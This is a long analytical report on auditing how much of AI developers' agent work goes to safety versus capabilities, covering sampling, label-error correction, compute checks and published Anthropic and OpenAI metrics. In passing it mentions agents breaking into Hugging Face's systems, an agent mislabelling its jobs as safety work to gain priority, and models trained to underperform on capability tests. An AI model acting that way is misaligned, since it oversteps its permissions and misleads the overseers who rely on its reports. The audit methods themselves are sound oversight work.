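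A correlation of 0.5 is high by the standards of some other fields. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations in practice lie between 0.00 and 0.20. At 0.20, the 400 tasks would provide as much information as about 83 independent tasks. But tasks in a project may well be more alike than students in a seminar, because people usually set up a project for a purpose.

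In surveys of people caught up in humanitarian emergencies, the design effect is often below 2 for acute malnutrition, which varies from child to child, but may be 10 or more for access to clean water, which neighbours tend to share (Bilukha, 2008, *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*). Agents' tasks in the same cluster seem likely to share a purpose, much as neighbours share access to water, so the design effect for purpose may also be high. An auditor would need a pilot sample to find out.

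Auditors can reduce the precision lost to clustering by choosing more projects and reading fewer tasks in each. Bilukha compares surveys of 30 clusters of 30 children with surveys of 67 clusters of 3. When clustering is strong enough to give the 900-child survey a design effect of 7, the 201-child survey is slightly more precise.

The best number of tasks per project depends on how long the auditor takes to get to know each project. Suppose she needs four hours to understand a project and 15 minutes to read a task. Her 20 projects and 400 tasks take 180 hours. In the same time she could read four tasks in each of 36 projects, or 144 tasks in total. With a correlation of 0.5, those 144 tasks are worth about 58 independent ones, while the 400 are worth about 38. She should still pick the four tasks in each project at random. Bilukha worries that survey teams who need only a few households in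 each place will choose the most convenient ones, and an auditor could make the same mistake by reading whatever tasks the project's staff suggest.

Steps within a single assignment are an extreme case of clustering. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected averaged more than 80 steps each, and most steps in a session presumably serve whatever the user wanted done. If the correlation between steps in the same session is near 1, reading 400 steps from 20 sessions is hardly better than reading one step from each. An auditor who has examined many agent actions may therefore have examined very few separate purposes.

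### Correcting for wrong labels

Mislabelling distorts the estimated share of a category most when the category is rare. Suppose that 6% of a developer's tasks are safety work, and that reviewers correctly label 90% of the safety tasks and 95% of the others. Of every 1,000 tasks, 60 are safety work, and the reviewers recognise 54 of them. They also mislabel 47 of the other 940 as safety work. The auditor therefore counts 101 safety tasks and reports a share of 10.1%. Nearly half of those 101 tasks are not safety work, and a larger sample would bring her estimate closer to 10.1%, not to the true 6%.

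Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The test's sensitivity is the proportion of true cases that it detects, and its specificity is the proportion of non-cases that it correctly clears. In the example, the reviewers' sensitivity is 0.90 and their specificity 0.95. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the way the observed share arises:

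observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented developer, the calculation is (0.101 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.051 / 0.85 = 0.06, which matches the true rate of 6%.

To use the formula, the auditor needs to know how often the reviewers are wrong. Measuring this requires a validation set, a group of tasks whose real purpose someone has established by a better method, perhaps by tracing the whole chain of instructions and interviewing the staff. The error rates in that set must also hold for the rest of the sample. A validation set full of clear-cut cases would understate the reviewers' error rates, since most errors come from tasks whose records leave the purpose unclear.

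When the true share is low, the corrected share is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 0.97 rather than 0.95, she would correct 10.1% to 8.2%. At 0.90 she would get 0.1%, and at 0.88 a negative share, which would at least alert her that something was wrong. According to Edwards and colleagues, an impossible value means that the observed share could not have arisen from the assumed error rates.

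An HIV survey in East Africa shows how much uncertainty correcting for a test's errors can add. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. In an earlier validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 true cases and correctly given negative results to 31 of 32 people without HIV. Correcting for these error rates cut the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people, with a single false positive among them.

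Suppose the auditor has 400 labels from the invented developer and checks the reviewers on 100 known safety tasks and 100 known others. Correcting for the reviewers' errors widens her margin from ±2.3 percentage points to about ±5.9. If she checks 50 safety tasks and 150 others instead, the margin falls to about ±5.2, because most of the uncertainty is about how often reviewers wrongly count other tasks as safety. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers, proposes a method for dividing the checks between the two groups to narrow the interval.

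The same approach would work if a language model labelled the tasks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. A model that correctly labels 60% of safety tasks and 50% of the others is barely better than guessing, and its labels are too inaccurate for any formula to correct.

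It also considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the share that experts find in a smaller set and adjusts it using the model's labels. Suppose experts label 300 random tasks and find that 7% are safety work. The model labels 12% of the same tasks as safety work, but only 10% of a much larger random sample. The experts' 300 tasks therefore seem to contain slightly more safety work than usual, so the auditor would lower the 7% by up to two points. How far she lowers it depends on a factor chosen to keep the variance low. This method works best when the experts' tasks are a random draw from the same list, which an auditor can arrange.

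She should be careful with the confidence interval too. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation, while several common alternatives treat the error rates as known exactly. Edwards and colleagues suggest repeatedly resampling both the main sample and the validation data to see how much the corrected estimate varies.

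For a compute-weighted share, the auditor also has to check whether reviewers' error rates differ between large and small tasks, because one mislabelled training run can outweigh hundreds of small repairs. If they do, she has to correct the estimate for each size group separately and then combine the corrected estimates.

### Work missing from the list

None of these methods helps with tasks that are not on the list. Suppose a hypothetical developer's list covers 80% of its agents' effort, and 10% of the listed effort is safety work. The true share of safety work is then between 8%, if none of the missing effort is safety work, and 28%, if all of it is. If the list covers a fraction c of all effort, and a fraction s of the listed effort is safety work, the true share lies between c × s and c × s + (1 − c).

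The gap between these limits always equals the missing fraction, no matter how many tasks the auditor reads, and sampling error adds further uncertainty. Coverage must be measured in the same unit as the share. In the earlier example with 100 large tasks, a list that omitted only those tasks would contain 99% of the tasks but about half the compute.

The auditor may have reason to think the true share is near one end of the range. A developer that wants to report a high safety share would leave out capabilities work, so its true share would be close to the lower limit. If the required minimum were 9%, the developer would pass with its listed share of 10%, even though its real share was 8%. A developer might also leave out work innocently, for example because one team uses a different platform.

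Listed records that the auditor can't read, including any the developer withholds as confidential, have a similar effect. Suppose that in a sample of 400 she finds 24 safety tasks and can't read another 20. The share of safety tasks in the sample could be anything from 6% to 11%. The PCAOB says that auditors testing whether a company follows its own rules should ordinarily treat an item they can't examine as a violation. By the same logic, an auditor testing whether safety work meets a minimum share would count the unreadable tasks as non-safety work, which gives the developer a reason to keep good records.

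### Checking the list

The PCAOB points out that a financial auditor can't find bills missing from a company's accounts by sampling the bills in them. She has to start from a source where the missing bills would appear, such as later payments to suppliers. For finding agents' tasks that are missing from the task records, the obvious source is the computing bill.

The simplest check is to compare the total compute a developer paid for with the total its records account for. Suppose a developer's bills show a million GPU-hours in a quarter. Serving customers used 300,000, jobs that staff launched themselves used 100,000, and the listed agent tasks used 560,000, which leaves 40,000 unexplained. If agents used all of those 40,000 hours, the list covers about 93% of the agents' compute. If safety work makes up 10% of the listed agent compute, its true share is then between 9.3% and 16%, depending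 on how much of the unexplained compute went to safety work.

This comparison is only as reliable as its figures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could spread its work over several data centres or cloud providers, making the total hard to see. The auditor would therefore need the bills from all of them, preferably from the providers themselves.

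A developer could also overstate the compute used by tasks on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how countries could check each other's AI development, describes several ways to do this. A developer could claim to have run a job more often than it did, or submit code with extra computations that it never ran. The reported total would still match the actual total, leaving the overstated hours free for undeclared work. A developer could also record agents' research as customer service, a category that a task auditor might not examine.

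To check for undeclared compute, the auditor can pick GPU-hours at random from the cluster's own logs and ask for the task record, customer workload or staff job behind each one. If she picks 300 and the developer can account for all of them, she can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the compute is undeclared. She should also compare the usage in each record with the log, since a matching record proves little if its usage figure is too high.

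Physical measurements could eventually provide an independent check on the logs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a GPU draws matches the work its owner has declared. For decoding, the stage in which a language model generates its output, the pattern stayed stable over five days, with false alarms in 0.6% of time windows on the two test days. Idle GPUs were less predictable, and the check flagged 9% of their windows in one set of recordings and 0.1% in another. Even a perfect version would identify only the type of computation, since a GPU presumably draws much the same current whether the model is generating text for an alignment experiment or for advertisements.

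The developer should give the auditor a complete, fixed list of task records before she makes her random draw. Otherwise, it could remove awkward tasks or rewrite their instructions once it knew which ones she had picked. To keep the contents private until then, the developer could give her a cryptographic hash of each record, a short string that would change if anyone altered the record. She would then draw random numbers that the developer couldn't predict, request the corresponding records, and check each one against its hash. This would prevent later tampering, but it wouldn't stop someone from writing a misleading instruction in the first place.

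### Sampling over time

A developer that knows when the auditor is coming can change what its agents do. Suppose a developer devotes 2% of its agents' tasks to safety for eleven months of the year and 30% in the month it expects an audit. If the number of tasks is the same every month, the true share for the year is 4.3%. An auditor who samples only the audit month will report about 30%. Anthropic's figure for the share of its compute used for safety has a related weakness because it covers a single week, even if nobody chose that week to flatter the company.

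The PCAOB says that the selection method should ideally be able to pick items from the entire period under audit. The auditor can ensure this by stratifying, which means dividing the list into groups, here months, and drawing a random sample from each. With 35 tasks from every month, 420 in all, she would estimate the share of safety tasks at about 4.3%, with a margin of ±1.8 points. She would also see that safety tasks were concentrated in the audit month, since she would expect ten or eleven from that month and fewer than one from each of the others.

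Stratified samples can also be more precise when, as Stevenson explains, items within a group are alike and the groups differ. Size and platform are other sensible ways to divide the list. An auditor could read the records of every very large task, then sample smaller tasks from each month and platform, so that every part of the company is examined. Auditors of public money already use such methods. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets out standard sampling methods for audits of EU funds, has an article on stratification and sampling over several periods.

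Repeated sampling lets the auditor make more precise estimates and watch for changes. If the share held steady at 6%, four quarterly samples of 400 tasks would each have a margin of error of ±2.3 percentage points, and together they would give an annual figure to within ±1.2 points. Quarterly samples are less reliable for detecting small changes. With 400 tasks in each sample, a fall from 6% to 3% between one quarter and the next would show up as statistically significant only about half the time. A single poor quarter might therefore go unnoticed, but a lasting decline would become clear as the samples accumulated.

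An auditor who works from stored records can find out what the agents were doing in March without being present at the time. The developer could improve its result for March only by doing more safety work that month or by falsifying the records as its agents created them. The auditor loses this advantage if the developer deletes its detailed logs after a few weeks. She would then have to sample often enough to reach the logs before they are deleted, on dates the developer couldn't predict, or require the developer to keep every record until she has sampled.

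## What developers' own counts have found

No developer appears to have published a count of its agents' tasks by purpose. Anthropic has come closest. For its September 2026 post, it rated a sample of its research tasks by how far AI had taken them over and calculated how much of one week's research compute went to safety. OpenAI has published more about what its agents do, but its only figure for safety research covers work by its human staff.

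### Rating 15,000 tasks for automation

Anthropic calls its first measurement the R&D Automation Index. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its records into 542 categories, and Claude models then studied and rated each category. The ratings follow a scale developed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 to AL5, and Mint explains four of its levels. The last column of this table applies those four levels to the invented reward-model job.

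| Level | What AI does | The reward-model job at that level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The researcher writes the test pairs, runs them and retrains the model herself |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | She tells an agent which pairs to write, checks them, then tells it how to run the test |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | She gives one instruction and reads the summary that evening |
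| AL5 | Everything, with no person involved | An agent notices the flaw, decides to fix it and puts a new reward model into use |

By August 2026 Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and AL5 for none of it. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Engadget notes that this includes the 26%, so at least 64% of the work was at AL3, where people still direct AI closely. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes the 90% as work in which Claude takes part in some way, which is too loose because it would also include the lighter help at AL1 and AL2.

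The share of work that Claude leads has grown very quickly. Mint puts it at less than 1% in February, while Soni, reporting for Reuters, gives 1% in March. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a thezvi blog post on how quickly AI is speeding up its own development, Benjamin Todd extrapolates the trend to near-full automation by the end of 2027. But some of the rise may come from how the scale works. If many kinds of task were just short of AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in the model would have raised them all to AL4 at about the same time. The next group of tasks could be harder.

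Soni, Mint and Engadget all report the 26% as a share of "work", which could mean tasks, hours or headings. Suppose Claude led 260 of 1,000 tasks, and each of those would take a person one hour, while each of the other 740 would take four. Claude would lead 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the hours.

Anthropic used its own models as graders and appears to have published no error rate for them. Errors between AL3 and AL4 matter most, since about nine-tenths of the work is rated at one of those two levels. If the graders wrongly raised 10% of AL3 work to AL4 and lowered 10% of AL4 work to AL3, a published share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 21%.

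The low February figure offers some reassurance. If half of Anthropic's work was at AL3 that month and the same graders rated it, they can't have wrongly rated more than about 2% of that work above AL3, or the published figure would have been above 1%. But by August more of the work was probably close to the line between levels, where mistakes are easier to make. A better test would be to have people rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

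### Using the same sample to study purpose

The index measures who does the work, so a task at AL4 could be an alignment experiment or a faster way to train the next model. Anthropic has already collected and sorted the tasks, which is much of what an audit of purpose would need. Someone would still have to give each task a second label for its purpose.

If the 15,000 tasks were a random sample and 6% of them were safety work, the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point. The sampling frame is a bigger concern. Anthropic drew on work records, Slack messages and documents, so the sample covers people's work as well as agents', and it may omit work that nobody discussed or wrote up. An agent's routine repairs seem more likely to be left out than a project with its own Slack channel.

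The 542 headings wouldn't be enough to label the purpose of tasks either. One data loader might feed an alignment experiment and another a flagship training run, so a reviewer would have to label the individual tasks. Rating automation by kind of task still makes sense, because if Claude can speed up one data loader from a short prompt, it can probably speed up another.

Anthropic's system for reviewing its agents' activity afterwards flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, according to Business Today. It flags roughly 100,000 a week, so it must process between 50 million and 100 million. If those transcripts cover the same activity as the billion or so agent decisions Anthropic analysed in August, each contains only about two to five decisions.

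Either the two figures cover different sets of agents, or a "transcript" is a small fragment of an assignment. If it is a fragment, most transcripts an auditor drew at random would be too short to show what the work was for, and she would need a way to link each one to the rest of its assignment and to the request that started it.

The monitor that checks actions in advance blocked about one decision in 47,000. If it keeps a log, an auditor could also pick logged actions at random and check that each belongs to a task on the developer's list. This check, too, would miss any agents that work outside the monitored platforms.

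### Safety's share of research compute

The second measurement does sort work by purpose. From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. According to Infobae, this category includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Alignment alone would therefore account for less than 6%, unless Anthropic counted some alignment work as capabilities.

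Reports differ in how carefully they describe this figure. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. But monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and the 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers.

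The choice of denominator would matter a lot to a regulator. The AI Futures Project has tentatively proposed a minimum for safety research, starting at about 5% of all a company's compute. If research took half of a company's compute and 6% of that half went to safety, safety research would get only 3% of the total, which is below the minimum.

Anthropic measures compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An evaluator can check the total against the computing bills, but the bills don't show how it was split between safety and capabilities, because a bill for 1,000 GPU-hours looks the same whatever the job was for. The accuracy of the split therefore depends on the labels, which Anthropic assigned itself.

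Anthropic calls its figures conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that compute as capabilities work. How conservative the figures are depends on how much of this compute there was. If it made up 10% of research compute, a developer that counted all of it as safety would report 16% instead of 6% for the same week's work, and one that split it evenly would report 11%.

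The rule may not make the figure conservative overall, because it covers only work that serves both aims equally. If Anthropic classified all other work by its main purpose, a project that was 70% safety and 30% capabilities would count entirely as safety. The AI Futures Project assumes that a fifth of the benefit of safety compute goes to capabilities, which would reduce the 6% to about 5%. It is hard to say whether the work Anthropic left out outweighs the capabilities gains from the work it included.

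Anthropic's warning that some safety research needs little compute is plausible, so the 6% is not a reliable measure of safety's share of the company's effort. The warning also makes the figure hard to criticise, because a company with a low share can say that its safety work needs few machines. Publishing staff time as well as compute would help readers judge.

### What the 12% refers to

Anthropic gave a second percentage for the same week, about 12%, which the press has interpreted in two ways. Soni, Mint and Business Today take it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety. Under the other interpretation, AI-driven research used about 12% of all research compute, and safety's share of that research would be unknown.

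The Reuters reading is more likely to be right. Three reports agree on it, but all three are based on the same post, so they aren't independent confirmation. Ghaffary's range of 6% to 12% "depending on the type of research" is imprecise, but it makes sense only if both numbers are shares for safety. On this reading, 12% is the published figure closest to what a compute-weighted audit of research agents would estimate.

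The two percentages also imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the research compute. If it had used more, the 12% of its compute that went to safety would have exceeded the 6% of all research compute that went to safety. The same arithmetic gives safety's share of the remaining compute for any assumed split between AI-driven and other research.

| AI-driven research's share of research compute | Safety's share of the rest |
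|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0% |

Safety's higher share of agents' work may reflect how Anthropic classified its largest training runs, rather than a tendency of agents to favour safety. If Anthropic counted those runs as work that people direct, they would add a great deal of capabilities compute to that category and lower safety's share of it. Agents' work could then have a higher safety share even if safety teams used agents no more than other teams did. Alternatively, safety teams may use agents more, since the weak-supervisor project shows that at least some alignment research suits agents well. A breakdown by job size would help tell these explanations apart.

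### One week in July

A week is a short period for measuring research compute, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute in a typical week, with 6 for safety and 60 for one training run. If that run finishes and nothing replaces it for a week, safety's share rises from 6% to 15%, although the safety teams still use 6 units. The share would fall again the next week if the developer started a larger run.

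Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on the pace of frontier AI development. If an agreement to slow development cut capabilities research, safety's share of compute would rise even if safety research stayed the same, so a regulator would want the absolute amount of safety compute as well as the percentage. The absolute amount is more commercially sensitive, because anyone who knew both figures could work out how much compute the company uses for research.

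Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. Measurements from a series of weeks would show how much the share normally varies, provided the company chooses the weeks before seeing the results. It could instead publish a quarterly average, which would be harder to influence and reveal less about when its training runs take place.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's first report on research acceleration, from September 2026, focuses on how much its researchers use coding agents. It counts eight hours of continuous agent work as one agent-workday, regardless of what the agent achieves. By mid-August, researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents were still working fewer hours than the staff. A later report by the Russian site iXBT,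 *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

The company also values the tokens that its researchers' agents use at the prices it charges customers.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $7,000 |
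| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

These are list prices, so they overstate what the agents cost OpenAI if it charges customers more than it pays to run the models. They also presumably leave out the cost of the experiments the agents launch.

The October figures show how unevenly the researchers use agents. At least a tenth of them used $23,000 or more a day, while half used $2,400 or less. The lower half therefore accounts for at most about 27% of the total. An auditor who chose researchers at random and read a few tasks from each would learn a lot about people who have little effect on the result. Whether the heaviest users work on safety or capabilities could determine how OpenAI's agent effort divides between the two.

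OpenAI used a framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August. Writing code for research and infrastructure was by far the largest use, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, and high-level planning remained rare.

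Safety and capabilities research both go through all six of these phases, so the phases don't separate one from the other. The code-writing phase, where most of the agents' work falls, would be the hardest to divide by purpose, since different teams often share infrastructure. But the classification suggests that OpenAI can label agent work in bulk. It could presumably add a label for purpose, though with more errors, because an agent's commands usually show that it is running an experiment more clearly than they show why.

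The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, adds success rates. From March to October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and, according to iXBT, 29% of those that involved building environments to train or test models.

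Differences this large affect how an auditor should count. Suppose agents attempt 100 safety tasks and complete 30, and attempt 100 capabilities tasks and complete 60. Safety makes up half of the attempts but only a third of the completed tasks. A developer that published either figure without explaining it could mislead people, even though both are accurate. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that success rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents, and that those choices may have changed as the models improved.

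### A split of human effort

In its follow-up, OpenAI reports that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on Safety and Alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes the growth to new hires and to existing researchers moving into the field, and says it accelerated after the company responded to the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iXBT misreads the 77% as an increase in the length of safety staff's working week.

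The increase seems to be a real shift of people towards safety, but it doesn't show what share of the research is on safety. Suppose a company starts the year with 100 workweeks in safety and 50 in each of four other areas. If safety rises to 177 and each of the others rises to 120, safety has grown by 77 workweeks and each of the others by 70, but safety's share of the total has fallen from 33% to 27%.

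The figure also leaves out the agents' work. If OpenAI's researchers now get 5.7 agent-workdays for each day they work themselves, human labour is only about 15% of the combined workdays. The other 85% would divide in the same way only if safety researchers used agents about as much as their colleagues do. If the people training the next flagship model ran sixteen agents each and the safety researchers ran four, a split of human time would greatly overstate safety's share of the combined work. iXBT reports that more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers run at least sixteen agents at once, but it doesn't identify their teams.

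OpenAI has also proposed a measure of progress that does not require counting effort. Its essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the perplexity of the company's models, a measure of how well they predict text they haven't seen, where lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. The essay proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

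Perplexity measures progress in pretraining, but alignment has no comparable metric, so people who want to know whether safety is keeping up tend to count inputs such as staff and compute. The essay's author expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but thinks progress there is unlikely to be fast enough to let pretraining accelerate as much as it could.

### Outside checks on these figures

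The clearest published example of an outsider checking such a count by a developer involves a staff survey. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how employees used the model. In May, METR published a review of that argument. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material for the review.

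METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. It also cited its earlier research, which had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one person's missing answer to a question as a negative one.

A single missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. The company can accurately report that none of the 20 said yes, but not that all 20 said no. If the missing answer would have been yes, the true figure is one in 20. If a negative answer supported Anthropic's case, as seems likely, the company interpreted the missing answer in its own favour. Financial auditors do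 the opposite when they count a document they can't examine as a violation.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. It objected that the report's evidence didn't support the report's conclusion. For future surveys, it recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options, and it urged Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR also wrote a second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

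A survey that asked researchers how their agents' time divides between safety and capabilities would have the same problems. Researchers who run a dozen agents at once may not know what each is doing, and they can easily tell which answer would make the company look good. METR's review suggests that an outside evaluator can improve such figures if she sees the individual answers as well as the summary. For Anthropic's compute split, the equivalent of those answers would be the label on each job.

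Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions what the company's staff report about their own productivity. It disputes the suggestion that the Mythos model made them four times as productive, and its author thinks well-informed employees would put the speedup of their labour closer to 1.5 times. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, nonetheless considers careful surveys one of the best measures currently available. Task records could usefully complement surveys because they don't depend on anyone's memory, although they can't show how long a person would have taken without AI.

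For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR looked much further into the company's data. As thezvi quotes it, METR saw training compute across many areas of research, spending on agents over time, internal surveys by team, and attributions of progress to individual staff. It also held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff's own reports of large gains were consistent with this estimate, but METR found them hard to interpret.

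Some of that data would also help check the compute split. An evaluator could compare spending on agents with the amount of AI-driven research that Anthropic counted in July, or check whether compute by research area is consistent with a 6% share for safety. But METR's public summary of the data it received doesn't mention labels that separate safety jobs from the rest. An evaluator would need those labels to verify the 6% or the 12%, and enough of the underlying records to judge whether the labels were right.

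## Whether a task record reveals what the task was for

An auditor can check a developer's labels only if the auditor and the developer mean the same thing by a task's purpose. The purpose could be what the person who assigned the task intended, what anyone later used the result for, or what the result changed. An agent finishes its record before anyone uses the result, so the record is better evidence of the intention than of the use or the effect.

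### Intention, use and effect

Suppose an AI developer's agent is told to "Make this training script faster". It finds that the processors spend a third of their time waiting for data, rewrites the code that feeds them, and checks that a run now takes six hours instead of nine. The instruction, the steps and the output could be identical in all four of these projects.

| Project | What the assigner intended | Who used the result | What it changed |
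|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next flagship model | Capabilities: cheaper training | The flagship team | More training for the same money |
| Teaching small models to lie, to test ways of catching them | Alignment: more experiments per week | The researcher and, two months later, the flagship team | More experiments and a cheaper flagship |
| Maintaining code that every team shares | No single purpose | Everyone | Mostly the work of the heaviest users |
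| A safety experiment that the company later cancelled | Alignment | Nobody | Nothing |

The work on the script for the lying experiments is classified differently under each meaning. It was alignment work by intention, because the researcher wanted to run more of the experiments. It served both alignment and capabilities in use, because the flagship team copied the script. If the experiments need 3,000 GPU-hours and the flagship run needs three million, the faster script saves 1,000 hours on the experiments and a million on the flagship. The task was almost entirely capabilities work when measured by the machine time it saved.

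Someone who wants to know what a developer is trying to do with its agents should label tasks by intention. An auditor can do this soon after the work is finished, and later events won't change the answer. A regulator who wants to slow the growth of capabilities has more reason to care about effects. In its alternative to publication, the AI Futures Project would have auditors verify that compute goes to safety research, which depends largely on intention and use, and estimate what a company would gain from the insights, which depends on effects.

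When one agent hands work to another, the relevant intention is that of the person who started the chain of tasks, since the helper agent may have aimed only to shorten the running time. If no person started the chain, the auditor has to go by how the work was used.

### How labels go wrong

An agent that divides up a job may tell each helper agent only what it needs to know, so a helper asked to fix a slow script may not be told that the script is for a study of lying models. Suppose every assignment at the invented developer produces six records, and only two of the six from a safety assignment mention safety. A reviewer who counts every task without a stated safety aim as capabilities work would put the share of safety work at 2% when the true share is 6%. Linking each subtask to the original request would prevent most of this error, as long as the request gives a reason.

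Other tasks are hard to label even with a full explanation, because they serve both safety and capabilities. Anthropic counts evaluation tests as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), but such tests can have other uses. For example, if an agent tests whether a new model can break into computer networks, safety staff need the result to decide which safeguards the model requires, and the product team can use it to sell the model to security companies. The rubric needs a rule for these cases, such as Anthropic's practice of counting ties as capabilities work.

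People can also find a new use for the result of a safety project long after an auditor has labelled it. The best-known case is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI presented it as a step towards safe AI. Five years later, the technique helped to make ChatGPT a successful product. An auditor who labelled the 2017 work as safety would have been right about the researchers' intention, but the label would have given little idea of the work's eventual effect on the industry.

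The AI Futures Project worries about a similar kind of reuse in compute that companies set aside for customers. A company could have an outside firm generate training data with its models and send the data back, or it could train on the logs of its customers' conversations. The group wants companies to agree not to do either. A similar ban would make little sense for safety research, because a company should apply what it learns about safety to its main models. The auditor therefore has to trace how the results are used in those models and check what effects they have besides improving safety.

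People may also have a reason to prefer one label. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's estimate of 6% relies on best-effort labels. It also quotes the company's registration statement to the US securities regulator, which says that Anthropic plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic had no legal minimum for safety work to meet when it labelled that week's work. If a regulator imposed one, managers would have a reason to label borderline jobs as safety work, and in most cases they could do so honestly by mentioning the safety benefit first.

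Agents also write part of the evidence, because they write the instructions for their helpers. If a developer's computing cluster gave safety jobs priority, an agent that had learned to finish quickly might start describing its jobs as safety work without anyone asking it to. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a reason a person gave at the start than to one that first appears in an agent's instructions to a helper.

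### What each layer of evidence adds

An auditor can usually tell from the instruction alone what kind of work an agent did, such as speeding up code or running a test, but often not what the work was for. Some instructions do make the purpose clear. For example, "Find out whether the model hides its reasoning from the monitor" is almost certainly safety work.

The auditor can learn a project's declared aim from its name and description, which is enough to show what many of the engineering tasks were for. The name and description don't help with code shared between projects, and they can be misleading. A project called "safety infrastructure" might have started as a tool for monitoring agents and ended up managing every large training run.

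An auditor who has the full transcript and the outputs can compare the declared aim with what the agent did. If the script was really made faster for the experiments on lying, she would expect somebody to have run it on small models. If the agent tested its changes only on a thousand processors, she should ask why. Transcripts can also reveal aims that nobody would declare. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might train their models to do badly on tests of AI research ability so as to avoid stricter limits, and it suggests having automated auditors review all of a company's AI research for signs of this.

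To check on later use, an auditor returns after some months to see which jobs ran the faster script and whether its code went into a released model. The company's version history should show direct copying, but it won't show when an engineer read the agent's summary and wrote something similar herself, so the check will miss some reuse.

The table gives invented results for one sample of tasks that a reviewer labels four times, each time with more evidence.

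| What the reviewer has seen | Clearly safety | Mixed or unclear | Clearly capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | 2% | 60% | 38% |
| The instruction and the project | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| The full transcript and outputs as well | 6% | 15% | 79% |
| A check on use six months later as well | 7% | 10% | 83% |

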